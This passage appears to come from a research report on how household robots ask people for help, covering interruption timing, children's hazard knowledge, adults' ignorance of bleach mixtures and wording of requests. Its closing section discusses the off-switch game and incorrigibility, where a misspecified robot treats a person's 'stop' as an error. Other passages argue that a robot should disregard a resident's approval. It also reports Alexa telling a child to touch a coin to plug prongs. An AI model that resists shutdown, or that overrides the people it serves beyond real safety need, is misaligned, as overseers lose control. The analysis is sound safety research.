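The first two columns of times cover visits on which the robot arrived while the participant was building. People responded much sooner when the hidden person chose the moment than when the timing was random. The classifier's advantage over random timing was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also rated the better-timed robots as more considerate. The median ratings were 9 out of 10 for the hidden person's timing, 7 for the classifier's and 4 for random timing. Participants in all three groups completed about the same number of tasks.

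A robot that waits for a good moment to ask doesn't necessarily get help sooner. Adding the wait before the robot approached to the time people took to respond gives about 65 seconds when the timing was random, 67 when a classifier chose it and 188 when a hidden person did. These totals are rough because they add an average to a median and leave out the requests people ignored. Still, waiting for a good moment used up most of the time saved after the request. Banerjee and colleagues don't count that wait as wasted, since the robot could look for another helper in the meantime, but in a home there may not be one.

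A robot with a question about the bottle can easily wait three minutes, and the resident will probably like it better if it does. If a towel is smoking, the robot should interrupt whatever the resident is doing. The robot therefore needs to estimate how long the problem can wait before it decides whether to interrupt.

The classifier may also need work before it suits a home. An earlier version scored almost perfectly on images from a controlled kitchen, but in pilot sessions for this experiment it often switched between answers when the scene had hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues improved it by adding information about posture. They also counted anybody who wasn't building as interruptible, a rule that in a home would include a resident asleep on the couch.

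### How quickly distracted drivers respond

Driving research has much better measurements of how fast a distracted person can take over from a machine. Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from the car's request for help, or from an event on the road that calls for it, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, gives the mean of those averages as 2.72 seconds and their range as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

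Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, a separate meta-analysis by Shi and Bengler, also found that drivers took longer after activities that occupied their hands or blocked their view.

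People also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review in which drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

A designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others without enough time to take over. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are skewed, with some people taking far longer than the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that the conditions that slowed drivers down also made their times more variable. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in their slides on the same analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions come from the outliers.

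Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. They advise against a very long buffer, partly because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. A home robot could have the same problem if it reports a towel that is near the hob but not yet smoking. The resident might glance over, see nothing wrong and be slower to look up next time.

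The actual times don't transfer well to a home. Drivers are already sitting at the controls, and the participants in these experiments knew they were in a driving study. They also had only a few things to do, such as braking or steering, and years of practice at them. A resident may be in the shower or asleep, and may never have thought about the robot's question. Liang and colleagues warn that take-over times can differ even between real cars and simulators. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers reported, less than half the figure from the pooled studies.

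For a home, then, 2.72 seconds is close to the fastest answer a designer can hope for, and most answers will take much longer. The findings about what slows people down are more useful than that figure. Somebody with both hands in bread dough will probably be slow to respond to a robot, just as a driver with a phone is slow to respond to a car. A robot with something urgent to report should say it aloud, because a message on its screen is easy to miss.

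### People who need the robot's help

People may be much more willing to help when the robot is working for them. In Nanavati and colleagues' game, the lost mail robot seldom got help, and its errand had nothing to do with the players. In Bajones and colleagues' study, by contrast, people couldn't finish their own task until they had helped the robot.

The study's 38 participants worked in pairs at separate desks, building Lego models. A robot called Hobbit carried bricks and showed them instructions, while an experimenter in the next room secretly controlled it. In the middle part of the session, every second movement went wrong. The robot said it was lost, couldn't reach the person, or was stuck against an obstacle, and asked for a push.

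Participants helped in all 112 cases, though one pair ignored several attempts until an experimenter came in and told them to follow the robot's instructions. The person who had given Hobbit its last command helped 90% of the time, and the person closest to it helped 79% of the time. These were often the same person. The malfunctions made no statistically significant difference to how intelligent or likeable participants found the robot, but the study was small. Participants soon found the repeated requests annoying.

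This is close to the best case for a robot that needs help, because the participants were in the room, were paid to take part and had little else to do. They were more cautious about an empty home. Bajones and colleagues asked whether they would let the robot move around their home alone during a two-week holiday. Eleven said yes, 13 said no, and another 11 would agree only if it navigated more reliably or if another person was there.

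Bajones and colleagues propose that a robot in trouble should first ask whoever gave it the last command, if that was recent, and otherwise the closest person it can see. If that person doesn't react within a set time, the robot tries the next person. This order makes sense when people are home, but for a scheduled chore, the last command probably came from the owner, who has gone out.

If the first person doesn't answer, the robot may have to contact others in turn, which uses up the time budget. If it gives each person two minutes, the third hears about the problem after four minutes. In an emergency it should contact them all at once. If each of three people has a 60% chance of answering in time, there is a 94% chance that at least one will, provided that they are available independently of each other. Families often go out together, though, and someone who sees that two others got the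 same message may leave it to them. The availability of a remote operator employed by the robot's maker wouldn't depend on the family's, but the operator may have other robots to help first, and can't help in time if an absent owner has to approve the connection.

The robot shouldn't rely on the first person it asks to pass the question on. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people assembled a puzzle with a robot arm and could reach a human assistant outside the room by saying "need help". On average, they took 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed help, and two never asked. A resident who doesn't know what is in the bottle may hesitate similarly before phoning somebody who does.

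Sometimes silence is a sign of danger. Hobbit's designers built it to help prevent and detect falls in long-term studies with older people. If a robot like this finds a resident on the floor, asks whether they are all right and hears nothing, it should call for help by default. Driving back to the charging station after 30 seconds, as Hobbit would have done in the Lego experiment, could leave an injured person on the floor for hours.

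### Late answers and careless answers

A busy person may answer too late, which lowers availability, or answer at once without looking, which lowers accuracy. If the person tends to say "yes, fine" without looking, the miss rate also rises.

A good default action handles most late answers, because the robot has already done something safe by the time the reply arrives. It still has to decide what to do with the reply. If it asked at ten in the morning what was in a bottle and the owner answers at six in the evening that it's water, the answer is just as useful as it would have been at ten. "Yes, go ahead" is less useful if the robot asked to do something in the bathroom, because somebody may have come home since ten and be taking a bath. The robot should check that the situation hasn't changed before it acts on old permission.

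Careless answers are harder to deal with, because the robot receives a prompt reply and has no obvious reason to doubt it. The driving studies don't show how common such answers would be. Martens and Zhang note that they measured how soon drivers took over, not how well. But Liang and colleagues report that very short time budgets lead to fast take-overs and poor driving afterwards, so hurrying a resident could make the answer worse.

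With the made-up penalties for the bottle, the expected loss is 11 if nobody replies and 51 if somebody says "yes, fine" without looking. Suppose a resident answers 90% of requests and is right 95% of the time when they look. If more than about 12% of their answers are a careless yes, the robot does better to put the bottle down without asking.

A robot could detect some of these answers. If a message takes five seconds to read and the reply comes after one second, the person probably didn't read it. If the person is in the same room as the robot, it could use its cameras to check whether they looked at the bottle. Banerjee and colleagues' robot already roughly estimates where people are looking. The robot can also ask an open question, such as "What is in this?" If the resident is cooking and calls back "just use it", the robot can leave the bottle where it is and ask again after dinner.

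## What if the only person there is a child?

A child who is home from school may well be the first to answer a robot that calls out from the bathroom. Whether she can judge the danger and whether she has the authority to decide are separate questions. A ten-year-old who watched her father fill the white bottle may know what is in it, but her father may not want her deciding what the robot sprays. Everyone might trust her visiting grandfather to decide, even if he has no idea what the bottle contains.

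### How well children recognise household dangers

*Children's recognition of dangerous household products* (2015) reports that, across three experiments, children aged between about one and a half and four and a half frequently mistook poisonous products for safe ones, and often touched them when left alone. In one experiment, 68 of the youngest children chose something to drink from pairs of bottles, each pair containing a drink and a dangerous product. In another, 119 children sorted objects into toys, drinks and dangerous things. Black or opaque bottles and symbols such as insects seemed to help the children recognize dangerous products, but a white bottle without a label has few such cues.

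School-age children do much better, at least with photographs. In *Children's perceptions of dangerous substances*, Pfeffer and Wilson (2004) showed 59 children aged 6 to 11 pictures of children coming across bleach, medicine, glue, alcohol and a syringe. In each of three age groups of about 20, between 15 and 18 children recognised all five. Awareness that bleach could do harm didn't differ significantly with age, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

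By age 8 or 10, children can rate danger much as their mothers do, on average. In *Mother–Child Conversations About Safety*, O'Neal and Plumert (2014) had 63 mothers and their 8- or 10-year-old children separately rate 12 photographs of a child doing something risky, such as using a drill or reaching over a red-hot stove burner. On a scale from 1 (very safe) to 4 (very unsafe), the children's average was 3.19 and the mothers' was 3.20. But when the pairs then discussed the photographs, all but three disagreed about at least one, and O'Neal and Plumert left those three pairs out of the main analysis.

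The dangers in those photographs were also visible, so the result is more relevant to the smoking towel than to the bottle, whose contents nobody could identify from the picture.

A child can also recognise a danger without expecting it to hurt anyone. Morrongiello, Schell and Stewart (2015), in *Older siblings as potential supervisors of younger siblings*, found that older siblings correctly identified about 98% of the risky behaviours in a set of photographs, while their mothers had expected 79%. But the siblings thought it unlikely that the younger child would try these things or get hurt doing so, and the mothers thought both fairly likely. A child like this might tell the robot that limescale remover is dangerous and still think one quick spray would be harmless.

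Teenagers still have trouble judging the dangers of chemicals. In *Children and Parents' Awareness Regarding Potential Hazards*, Tsitsimpikou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 340 Greek children aged around 13. A third believed that the chemical products they used posed no risk to health or the environment. Only 3.7% understood the warning symbol for lasting harm such as cancer, and their parents did no better. Fewer than a quarter of the children's questionnaires came back, so the percentages may not hold for Greek teenagers in general.

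### Who may decide

Even a child who is right about the bottle may not have the authority to let the robot use it. The closest research is on smart homes, where several people share devices such as locks, lights and voice assistants.

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 American adults. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities of internet-connected home devices, such as seeing which lights are on, and said whether each of six people should have it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a teenager, a child in elementary school, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

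Nearly all participants wanted their spouse to always have every capability except deleting the device's records. They were willing to let other people control the lights and thermostat while at home. For many other capabilities, their answers depended on the action as well as the person, even within a single device. He and colleagues give the example of a babysitter, who can unlock the front door from inside without much risk but could do more damage by setting it to unlock whenever somebody rings the bell.

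A household robot needs permissions detailed enough for a parent to let a teenager start it on the laundry but not choose its cleaning chemicals, and to let a professional cleaner choose the chemicals but only during working hours. *KRATOS* (2019), which presents an access system for shared homes, reports that most platforms at the time gave a person either full control or none. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019) describes a month-long trial in seven households of an app with finer controls, where permissions could depend on a person's location or on supervision.

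Few families will fill in a table of permissions for every chore, so He and colleagues looked for default settings that most people would accept. They asked only adults, though, so their results show what the people in charge would like. In real households, people argue over who controls a device. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) mentions siblings who lock each other out of media accounts as a punishment, and parents and children who compete for control of an Amazon Echo speaker. Families will have the same quarrels over a robot that takes orders from whoever spoke last.

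### When a machine talks to a child

A robot can influence a child's answer by how it asks. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people say aloud which of three lines matches a reference line. The correct answer is obvious, but on 12 of the 18 trials everybody who speaks before the participant gives the same wrong answer.

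Sixty adults did the task alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. The adults made more mistakes when the other people were wrong, but the robots had no measurable effect on them. Then 43 children aged 7 to 9 did it, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots were less accurate on the trials where the robots were wrong, and 74% of their wrong answers on those trials matched the robots' answer, compared with about half if they had picked between the two wrong lines at random.

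A single household robot might have less influence than three robots that agree with each other, and children who defer to robots about lines might not do so about bleach. Vollmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult experimenter who had brought in the robots. That wouldn't reassure a parent much, since a household robot also comes with an adult's approval.

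This matters because robots tend to ask leading questions, as Pathak and Krishna found. Suppose a robot asks a child, "This is water, isn't it?" On her own, she would judge the bottle correctly 80% of the time, but half the time she simply agrees with the robot. If one such bottle in twenty is dangerous, her "yes" lowers the probability of danger only from 5% to about 3.4%, because she is mostly repeating the robot's guess. With the penalties used earlier, spraying at that risk has an expected loss of 34, compared with 10 for putting the bottle down.

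*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) reviews research showing that young children often pause mid-sentence, which often causes voice assistants to respond too early. If a child says "It's water... no, that's the other one", the robot may stop listening after "water".

A machine can also endanger a child by suggesting an activity. In 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. The BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* reports that Alexa told her to push a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. Her mother overheard and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" She later said her daughter was too smart to have done it. Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge'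 to child* (2021), Alexa had reportedly based the suggestion on an article warning about such challenges.

Once the software had failed, only a parent within earshot and her own good sense protected the girl. With no adult at home, she would have had only her good sense. She never touched the plug, so the case isn't evidence that children obey machines. A current AI model would probably recognise the coin trick as dangerous, but a robot could make a similar mistake with a more ordinary request. "Please take the towel off the hob, I can't grip it" is a reasonable thing to say to an adult, but it could put a child at risk.

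Children may also get used to taking instructions from robots. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) placed a talking robot for a week with ten families who had children aged 9 to 12. The robot asked the children about their school day, reminded them of things and helped them get ready in the morning. Families found it helpful, partly because it took some of these tasks off the parents. A child who packs her bag every morning because the robot told her to may not stop to think when it tells her to pick up a bottle.

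### Telling whether the speaker is a child

To treat children differently, the robot has to detect when it is talking to one. It can use the person's voice, face and height as clues. Age-estimation software, trained on recordings or photographs of people whose ages are known, estimates a new person's age from features such as the pitch of the voice or the proportions of the face. A depth camera can measure height directly.

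Each clue fails for different people. A fifteen-year-old boy may sound like a man, and a twelve-year-old girl may be as tall as her mother. An adult who uses a wheelchair or is kneeling to clean the bath may look short to the robot. Combining the clues helps, but a designer still needs to know what share of children at each age the system takes for adults, measured in ordinary rooms with poor light and people facing the wrong way. The system's average error in years is less useful, because an error of three years makes no difference with a child of five but can lead the system to take a fifteen-year-old for an adult.

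A robot that lives with a family has an easier option, which is to learn who the members are. Figueiredo recommends that children have their own profiles, because assistants on shared devices easily confuse one user with another. Profiles don't help with a visiting friend, and storing children's faces and voices creates a privacy problem. The voice a robot hears may also not belong to anyone in the room. Figueiredo and colleagues mention a Burger King television commercial that set off Google's voice assistants in people's homes. A robot with cameras can at least check that somebody is there and speaking.

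One of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose an adult in this home is right about the bottle 95% of the time, while a child always says it's fine. With the earlier penalties, the robot should put the bottle down if there is more than about a 12% chance that the speaker is a child. It should therefore put the bottle down even if the voice is 80% likely to be an adult's.

If the robot mistakes an adult for a child, the bathroom stays half-cleaned and the adult is annoyed, especially if the robot tells them to find a grown-up. A more tactful robot would send a confirmation request to an adult resident's phone whenever it was unsure. He and colleagues point out that relying on phones loses the convenience of speaking to a device, but that speaking a password aloud is often insecure. In a family home, the children would soon overhear the password and learn it.

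In the towel example, the robot can turn off the hob before identifying the speaker. It needs to identify them only if it is about to ask them to do something.

### What a robot may ask of a child

One cautious design rule is that a robot may ask a child to fetch an adult or move away, but must never accept the child's permission or ask the child to handle the hazard.

If the father is at home, the rule works well for the bottle. The robot asks the girl to bring him to the bathroom, which takes her a minute, and he has the authority to decide. She may also know something useful. If she says "Dad put vinegar in it", she may mean that the bottle is harmless, but vinegar also releases chlorine gas when it meets bleach, so the robot should stop. If she says "water", the robot should still leave the bottle alone until her father comes.

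So the rule needs a small addition. What a child says can move the robot towards its safe default action but not away from it. This also covers the towel, where the safe default is to turn off the hob. The robot should do that even if a child says "Leave it, Mum's cooking".

When no adult is at home, putting the bottle down may no longer be safe enough. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Household cleaning products remain a major pediatric injury risk* (2026) reports that cleaning products send a child aged five or under to an American emergency department every 35 minutes, with one- and two-year-olds at greatest risk. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (2026) reports that the bleach involved came most often in spray bottles. The hospital advises parents to store cleaning products up high and out of sight, preferably in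 a locked cabinet. If a robot stops work to protect the family from chlorine gas but leaves a spray bottle on the bathroom floor, a toddler can still pick it up. The robot should put the bottle out of reach, keep the child away from the wet tiles if it can, and message a parent.

If the only person at home is a toddler, the robot can't send them to fetch anybody. The lack of an adult is then a more urgent problem than the bottle, so the robot should call the parents at once.

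The towel is a harder case. If the robot can turn off the hob, it does so, tells the child to leave the kitchen, and calls an adult. If the towel is still smoking, it also calls the fire service. Suppose, though, that the robot can't turn the knob and a ten-year-old can. She has probably used a cooker or something like it before. Harré surveyed 421 schoolchildren aged 7 to 13 in Auckland, and even among the youngest, most said that without help they did several things at home that could burn them, such as making hot drinks or running a bath.

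On an ordinary day she would probably manage. Here she would have to reach past a towel that might catch fire, because the robot had told her to, and it might not be able to pull her back. Under the rule, she should get out instead, even though some kitchens will burn that a child could have saved. Most parents would accept that. They would be better off still if the robot treated a home with only a child in it as empty when deciding which chores to leave for later.

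The rule could allow a little more than fetching and moving away. A reasonable limit is that a request to a child must be harmless even if the robot has completely misunderstood the situation. Under that limit, the robot could ask a child to press a cooker's cut-off switch beside the kitchen door, but not one on the wall behind the hob.

The robot should ask the child for something specific. *You have to listen to me because I'm in charge* found that giving older siblings explicit instructions to stop a younger child from doing particular risky things improved their supervision, compared with siblings who had no such instructions. "Take your brother to the living room and stay there with him" is likely to work better than "be careful". The study also starts from the finding that younger children get hurt more often when a sibling is supervising, so the robot should rely on a sibling only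 until an adult arrives.

### Adults who cannot judge the danger

Some adults can't judge the danger either, including some people with dementia and people who are confused by a fever or a new medicine. Many would find it insulting to be put in the same category as children, and doing so would often be wrong, because dementia affects people differently and can affect the same person differently from one day to the next. Someone who can no longer manage their bank account may still know what they keep under the sink. English law presumes that an adult can make a given decision unless there is evidence otherwise, and it considers each decision separately.

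Relatives may not be reliable judges of this. The mothers in Morrongiello and colleagues' study knew their children well but still underestimated how many dangers the children would recognise. An adult son or daughter who sets up a robot for a parent could easily make the same mistake.

The robot could instead ask everybody the same question: "What is in this bottle, and how do you know?" An answer such as "I filled it from the tap this morning" is better evidence than "it's fine", whoever gives it. The question won't catch every mistake, because a confused person can give a detailed, confident answer. For the few actions that could seriously hurt somebody, it is simpler to restrict the robot. If it never sprays an unidentified liquid onto bleach, whatever anyone tells it, nobody has to prove they are competent to answer. When one person does need extra limits, the family can agree them with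 that person in advance, and the resident can still decide everything else, including whether the robot finishes the bathroom today.

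## What if the person knows no more about the danger than the robot?

A healthy adult in her own bathroom can hear the robot's request, pay attention to it and decide what happens to her tiles, but she may still know too little about cleaning products to keep herself safe. The robot has then interrupted her for an answer no better than its own guess, and it may trust that answer more than it should.

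### What adults know about bleach

In May 2020, 502 American adults answered a survey about cleaning products. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*. They found that 58% of respondents knew not to mix bleach with ammonia, and only 35% knew not to mix it with vinegar. Either mixture can give off gases that badly damage the lungs. Yet 82% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they knew how to clean and disinfect their homes safely.

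Respondents' confidence was a weak guide to their knowledge. In *Safe Use and Storage of Cleaners, Disinfectants, and Hand Sanitizers*, Gharpure, Miller and colleagues (2021) scored each person on how many of nine safety statements they recognised. The median was about 5.4 among people who said they knew how to clean safely and 3.2 among those who didn't. So a robot that asks "Are you sure?" learns a little from the reply, but a resident who is sure may still not know about the danger.

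These figures probably don't mean that two in three Americans would pour vinegar into bleach. All nine statements were true, and people ticked the ones they had heard were true. A person in a hurry could leave a box empty without believing the statement was false, and anyone who ticked every box without reading got full marks.

Careless respondents can badly distort a survey like this. In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) asked nearly 1,300 people the CDC's questions about cleaning habits and added checks, such as whether the person had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. As in the CDC's survey, about 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. In the second of two samples, the researchers also asked people to confirm their answers, and no credible report of drinking a cleaner remained. They didn't analyse the questions about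 knowledge, so the 35% could be too high or too low.

Alwan, Almazrouei and colleagues (2023) reversed the statements about mixing in a newer survey, *Evaluation of public awareness and performance*. Of the 750 adults they surveyed in the emirate of Abu Dhabi in late 2021, 26% agreed that bleach should be mixed with vinegar, and 27% agreed that it should be mixed with ammonia. Agreeing with a false statement is better evidence of a mistaken belief than leaving a box empty. But a fifth of them said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach at least sometimes, which suggests that many weren't reading closely either. Most were also under 30, and the researchers recruited them online.

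These percentages may not be exact, but it would be rash for a designer to assume that a typical resident knows which products react. People seem to know more about the dangers of single products. In *Caregivers’ knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding household product safety and poisoning prevention*, a survey of 1,917 caregivers in Saudi Arabia, 86% rated bleach as very harmful to a child who swallowed it. The danger in the bathroom comes from combining two products, each of which the resident may have used safely for years.

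She may also know a rule without following it. In the American survey, 86% of people knew that they should read product labels, but only 47% said that anyone in their household had done so in the past month. Some bottles have no label to read, and these may be fairly common. The American Cleaning Institute (2025), an industry body, reports that more than half of Americans keep laundry products in decorative or clear containers, plan to do so, or would consider it.

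### Two people who are right equally often

The earlier calculation for the bottle gave each person a single accuracy, η, for dangerous and harmless bottles alike. Somebody who has never heard of a hazard makes more lopsided mistakes. They correctly approve nearly all the harmless bottles and wrongly approve most of the dangerous ones. To allow for this, let m be the miss rate and f the share of harmless bottles that the person calls dangerous. The expected loss from asking becomes:

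c + (1 − α)D + α[pmH + (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)D]

The other values stay the same, and one bottle in twenty is dangerous, so putting the bottle down without asking still has an expected loss of 10.

| Resident | Dangerous bottles called safe (m) | Harmless bottles called dangerous (f) | Right overall | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 5% | 5% | 95% | 5.1 |
| Easy-going | 70% | 2% | 95% | 33.8 |
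| Wary | 2% | 30% | 71% | 5.9 |

The even-handed and easy-going residents each make about five mistakes over a hundred bottles, but the robot should ask only the even-handed one. Most of the even-handed resident's mistakes leave a bathroom half-cleaned. The easy-going resident approves three or four of the five dangerous bottles, so most of his mistakes release chlorine gas. A manufacturer that scored people by how often they were right would rate these two the same. It would rank the wary resident far below both, even though he is nearly as good to ask as the even-handed one.

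Asking a person who calls 2% of harmless bottles dangerous is worthwhile only if they miss fewer than about 17% of dangerous ones. In the CDC's survey, 65% of respondents didn't identify bleach and vinegar as a pair to keep apart. If the white bottle holds vinegar, an easy-going resident with a miss rate of 70% may therefore be quite ordinary.

### Asking for a fact instead of a verdict

The robot and the resident usually lack different information. A current language model has almost certainly learned from its training text that mixing acids with bleach is dangerous, but it has no information about what somebody poured into a particular bottle. The resident may remember what she poured but not know about the danger. She could then answer the robot's question "What is in this?", but to answer "Is it safe to spray this?" she would also need to know about the danger.

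Suppose that, when a bottle is dangerous, she remembers its contents 90% of the time and has a 35% chance of knowing that they react with bleach. If the robot asks her whether the bottle is dangerous, she must both remember and know, so she catches the danger about 32% of the time. If it instead asks what is in the bottle and works out the chemistry itself, the danger goes unnoticed only when she misremembers. Her knowledge is the same, but the miss rate falls from about 68% to 10%. With f at 2%, the expected loss from asking falls from 33.1 to 7.1, which is enough to make her worth asking.

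These numbers depend on the robot applying the rule once it hears "vinegar". A designer would want to test that and probably put the few worst combinations in ordinary code. A better question also can't help if a previous tenant left the bottle behind and neither the person nor the robot knows what is in it. In that case, the robot should put it down.

### Fitting the words to the listener

Inverse semantics is a method robots can use to choose the wording of a help request. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues introduced it in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), for robots that assembled furniture and sometimes needed somebody to hand them a part. The method reverses the process of following instructions, in which a robot starts with words and works out which action they mean. The robot instead starts with the action it needs, considers various sentences, estimates how likely each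 is to get a listener to take that action, and says the one most likely to work.

Ekpo and colleagues describe three versions of the method. The simplest, S0, always says "Help me". S1 picks words that fit the needed action and the scene, but doesn't consider how somebody might misunderstand them. S2 also models the listener. If the room has one table leg, "hand me the table leg" is enough for S2, but if there are three, it favors a longer request that specifies which one.

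S2 models one general listener, but real listeners differ in what they know. Ekpo and colleagues built their browser game to measure how much these differences hurt performance. Of its 240 participants, 62 wrote requests on the robot's behalf, 53 were listeners with reference information and 125 were listeners without it. The four tasks were driving a robot to a hidden goal, connecting two of its parts, finding an object in a building, and finding a room and then making a repair there.

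Informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of all trials and uninformed listeners in 47.9%, but the gap was smaller when both kinds of listener received the same request. On those 321 requests, informed listeners succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 60.1%. Only the informed listener succeeded on 80 of these requests, and only the uninformed listener on 26. The result held up in most statistical checks, but the difference fell just short of significance when Ekpo and colleagues compared each listener's overall success rate.

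Wording made the biggest difference when people had to connect parts with invented names:

| What the request contained | Informed listeners who succeeded | Uninformed listeners who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible descriptions | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible descriptions only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own styles, so those who described the parts may have written better requests in other ways too. Still, a name the listener has never heard is close to useless, and adding a description didn't seem to hurt listeners who knew the name. When listeners had to find an object, the gap between the two groups was small, probably because they could explore.

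Ekpo and colleagues then had three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) write one request each for eight scenes, and tested the requests on 70 people. Informed listeners did about 16 percentage points better than uninformed ones, almost the same gap as for requests by human writers. The researchers had not asked the models to write for a particular audience, so the models might do better if a robot told them that the resident has never seen its parts.

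A better model of the listener doesn't automatically solve the problem either. The researchers used versions of S1 and S2 to choose among requests people had written. S1's choices worked 87.5% of the time for informed listeners and 25% for uninformed ones, while S2's worked 62.5% of the time for both. The gap disappeared partly because informed listeners did worse with S2's choices. Each method chose only eight requests, so these percentages are rough.

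All of this concerns repairs and retrieval, where the robot already knows what the person needs to do. In the bathroom, it doesn't know whether the answer should be yes or no. If a designer applied inverse semantics to "May I spray this?" and counted permission as success, the method would look for the wording most likely to get a yes, which would produce a leading question. For a question about danger, the robot should prefer wording that would get different answers from a resident with a harmless bottle and a resident with a dangerous one.

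### What people read into a robot's question

A resident may also assume that a robot clever enough to ask about one thing has checked everything else. If it asks "Can I use the white bottle to finish the tiles?", she may think it has already checked that the chemicals are safe and is only asking whether she is saving the bottle for something. Neither then considers safety, because each relies on the other to do it.

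People can trust a robot far more than its record deserves. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the experimenters set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions, including those it had just guided badly. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

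Robots didn't sway the adults in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they could see for themselves which line was right. Somebody in a smoke-filled corridor, by contrast, is unsure and has little time. If the adults resisted because they could check the answer, a resident is most likely to defer to the robot about things she can't check, such as the contents of the bottle.

The fire experiment differs from the bathroom case in two ways. Its participants may reasonably have supposed that researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger, and the robot was giving directions rather than asking for advice. But residents will have a similar reason to trust a household robot, since a company has sold it to them as safe to have around.

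Few residents are likely to ask the robot what it has checked. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions the participants would want to ask the robot. Participants rated questions about how the robot makes sure its actions are correct among the most important, but relatively few of the questions they asked were of this kind. People who described themselves as novices were more likely to ask for simple facts, such as what the robot had done.

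The robot should therefore mention the possible danger without being asked: "I can't tell what is in this bottle, and I haven't ruled out that it reacts with the bleach on the tiles." The few extra seconds this takes don't matter with a bottle, and the warning tells a resident who knows nothing about chemistry that the contents may be dangerous.

### How much a doubtful "yes" is worth

The robot can combine a resident's answer with what it believed before. With these penalties, spraying is the better choice only if the probability of harm is below 1%, because D is a hundredth of H. Before anybody answers, the probability is 5%. If the even-handed resident says "safe", it falls to about 0.3%, so the robot can spray. If the easy-going resident says "safe", it falls only to 3.6%, so the robot should still put the bottle down.

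If the robot knows in advance that it won't act on a resident's "yes", it has no reason to bother him by asking, because his answer won't change what it does. Usually it will learn only from the answer that it shouldn't rely on him. Somebody who replies "it's fine, they're all the same" shows that he hasn't considered the question, and the robot would be right to stop even though he told it to go on.

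Many people would be uneasy about a machine that second-guesses its owner, and researchers in AI safety have studied when one should.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, the robot wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action with value U to the person, where switching off has value 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, the expected values are:

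- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because it is uncertain about U, and it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain.

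For the bottle, U is +10 if the contents are harmless, because the bathroom gets finished, and −990 if they aren't. Acting is worth −40 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for somebody who always knows is worth 9.5. Waiting for the easy-going resident and then obeying him is worth about −25, so with him the robot does better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. They show that the reason to wait shrinks as the errors increase, and can disappear unless the robot is very unsure of U. In their model, however, the person is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. That describes slips of attention fairly well, but not a resident who has never heard that vinegar reacts with bleach. She can make her worst mistakes even after careful thought, because she doesn't know that anything is at stake.

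Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, also objects to the robot's side of the model, pointing out that the robot defers only because it treats the person's command as evidence about what is valuable. If its designers are wrong about the range of goals it should consider possible, it may misinterpret the command and see no reason to obey. For example, a household robot that gave no weight to a resident's asthma could conclude that her "stop" was an error.

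### Orders from somebody who makes mistakes

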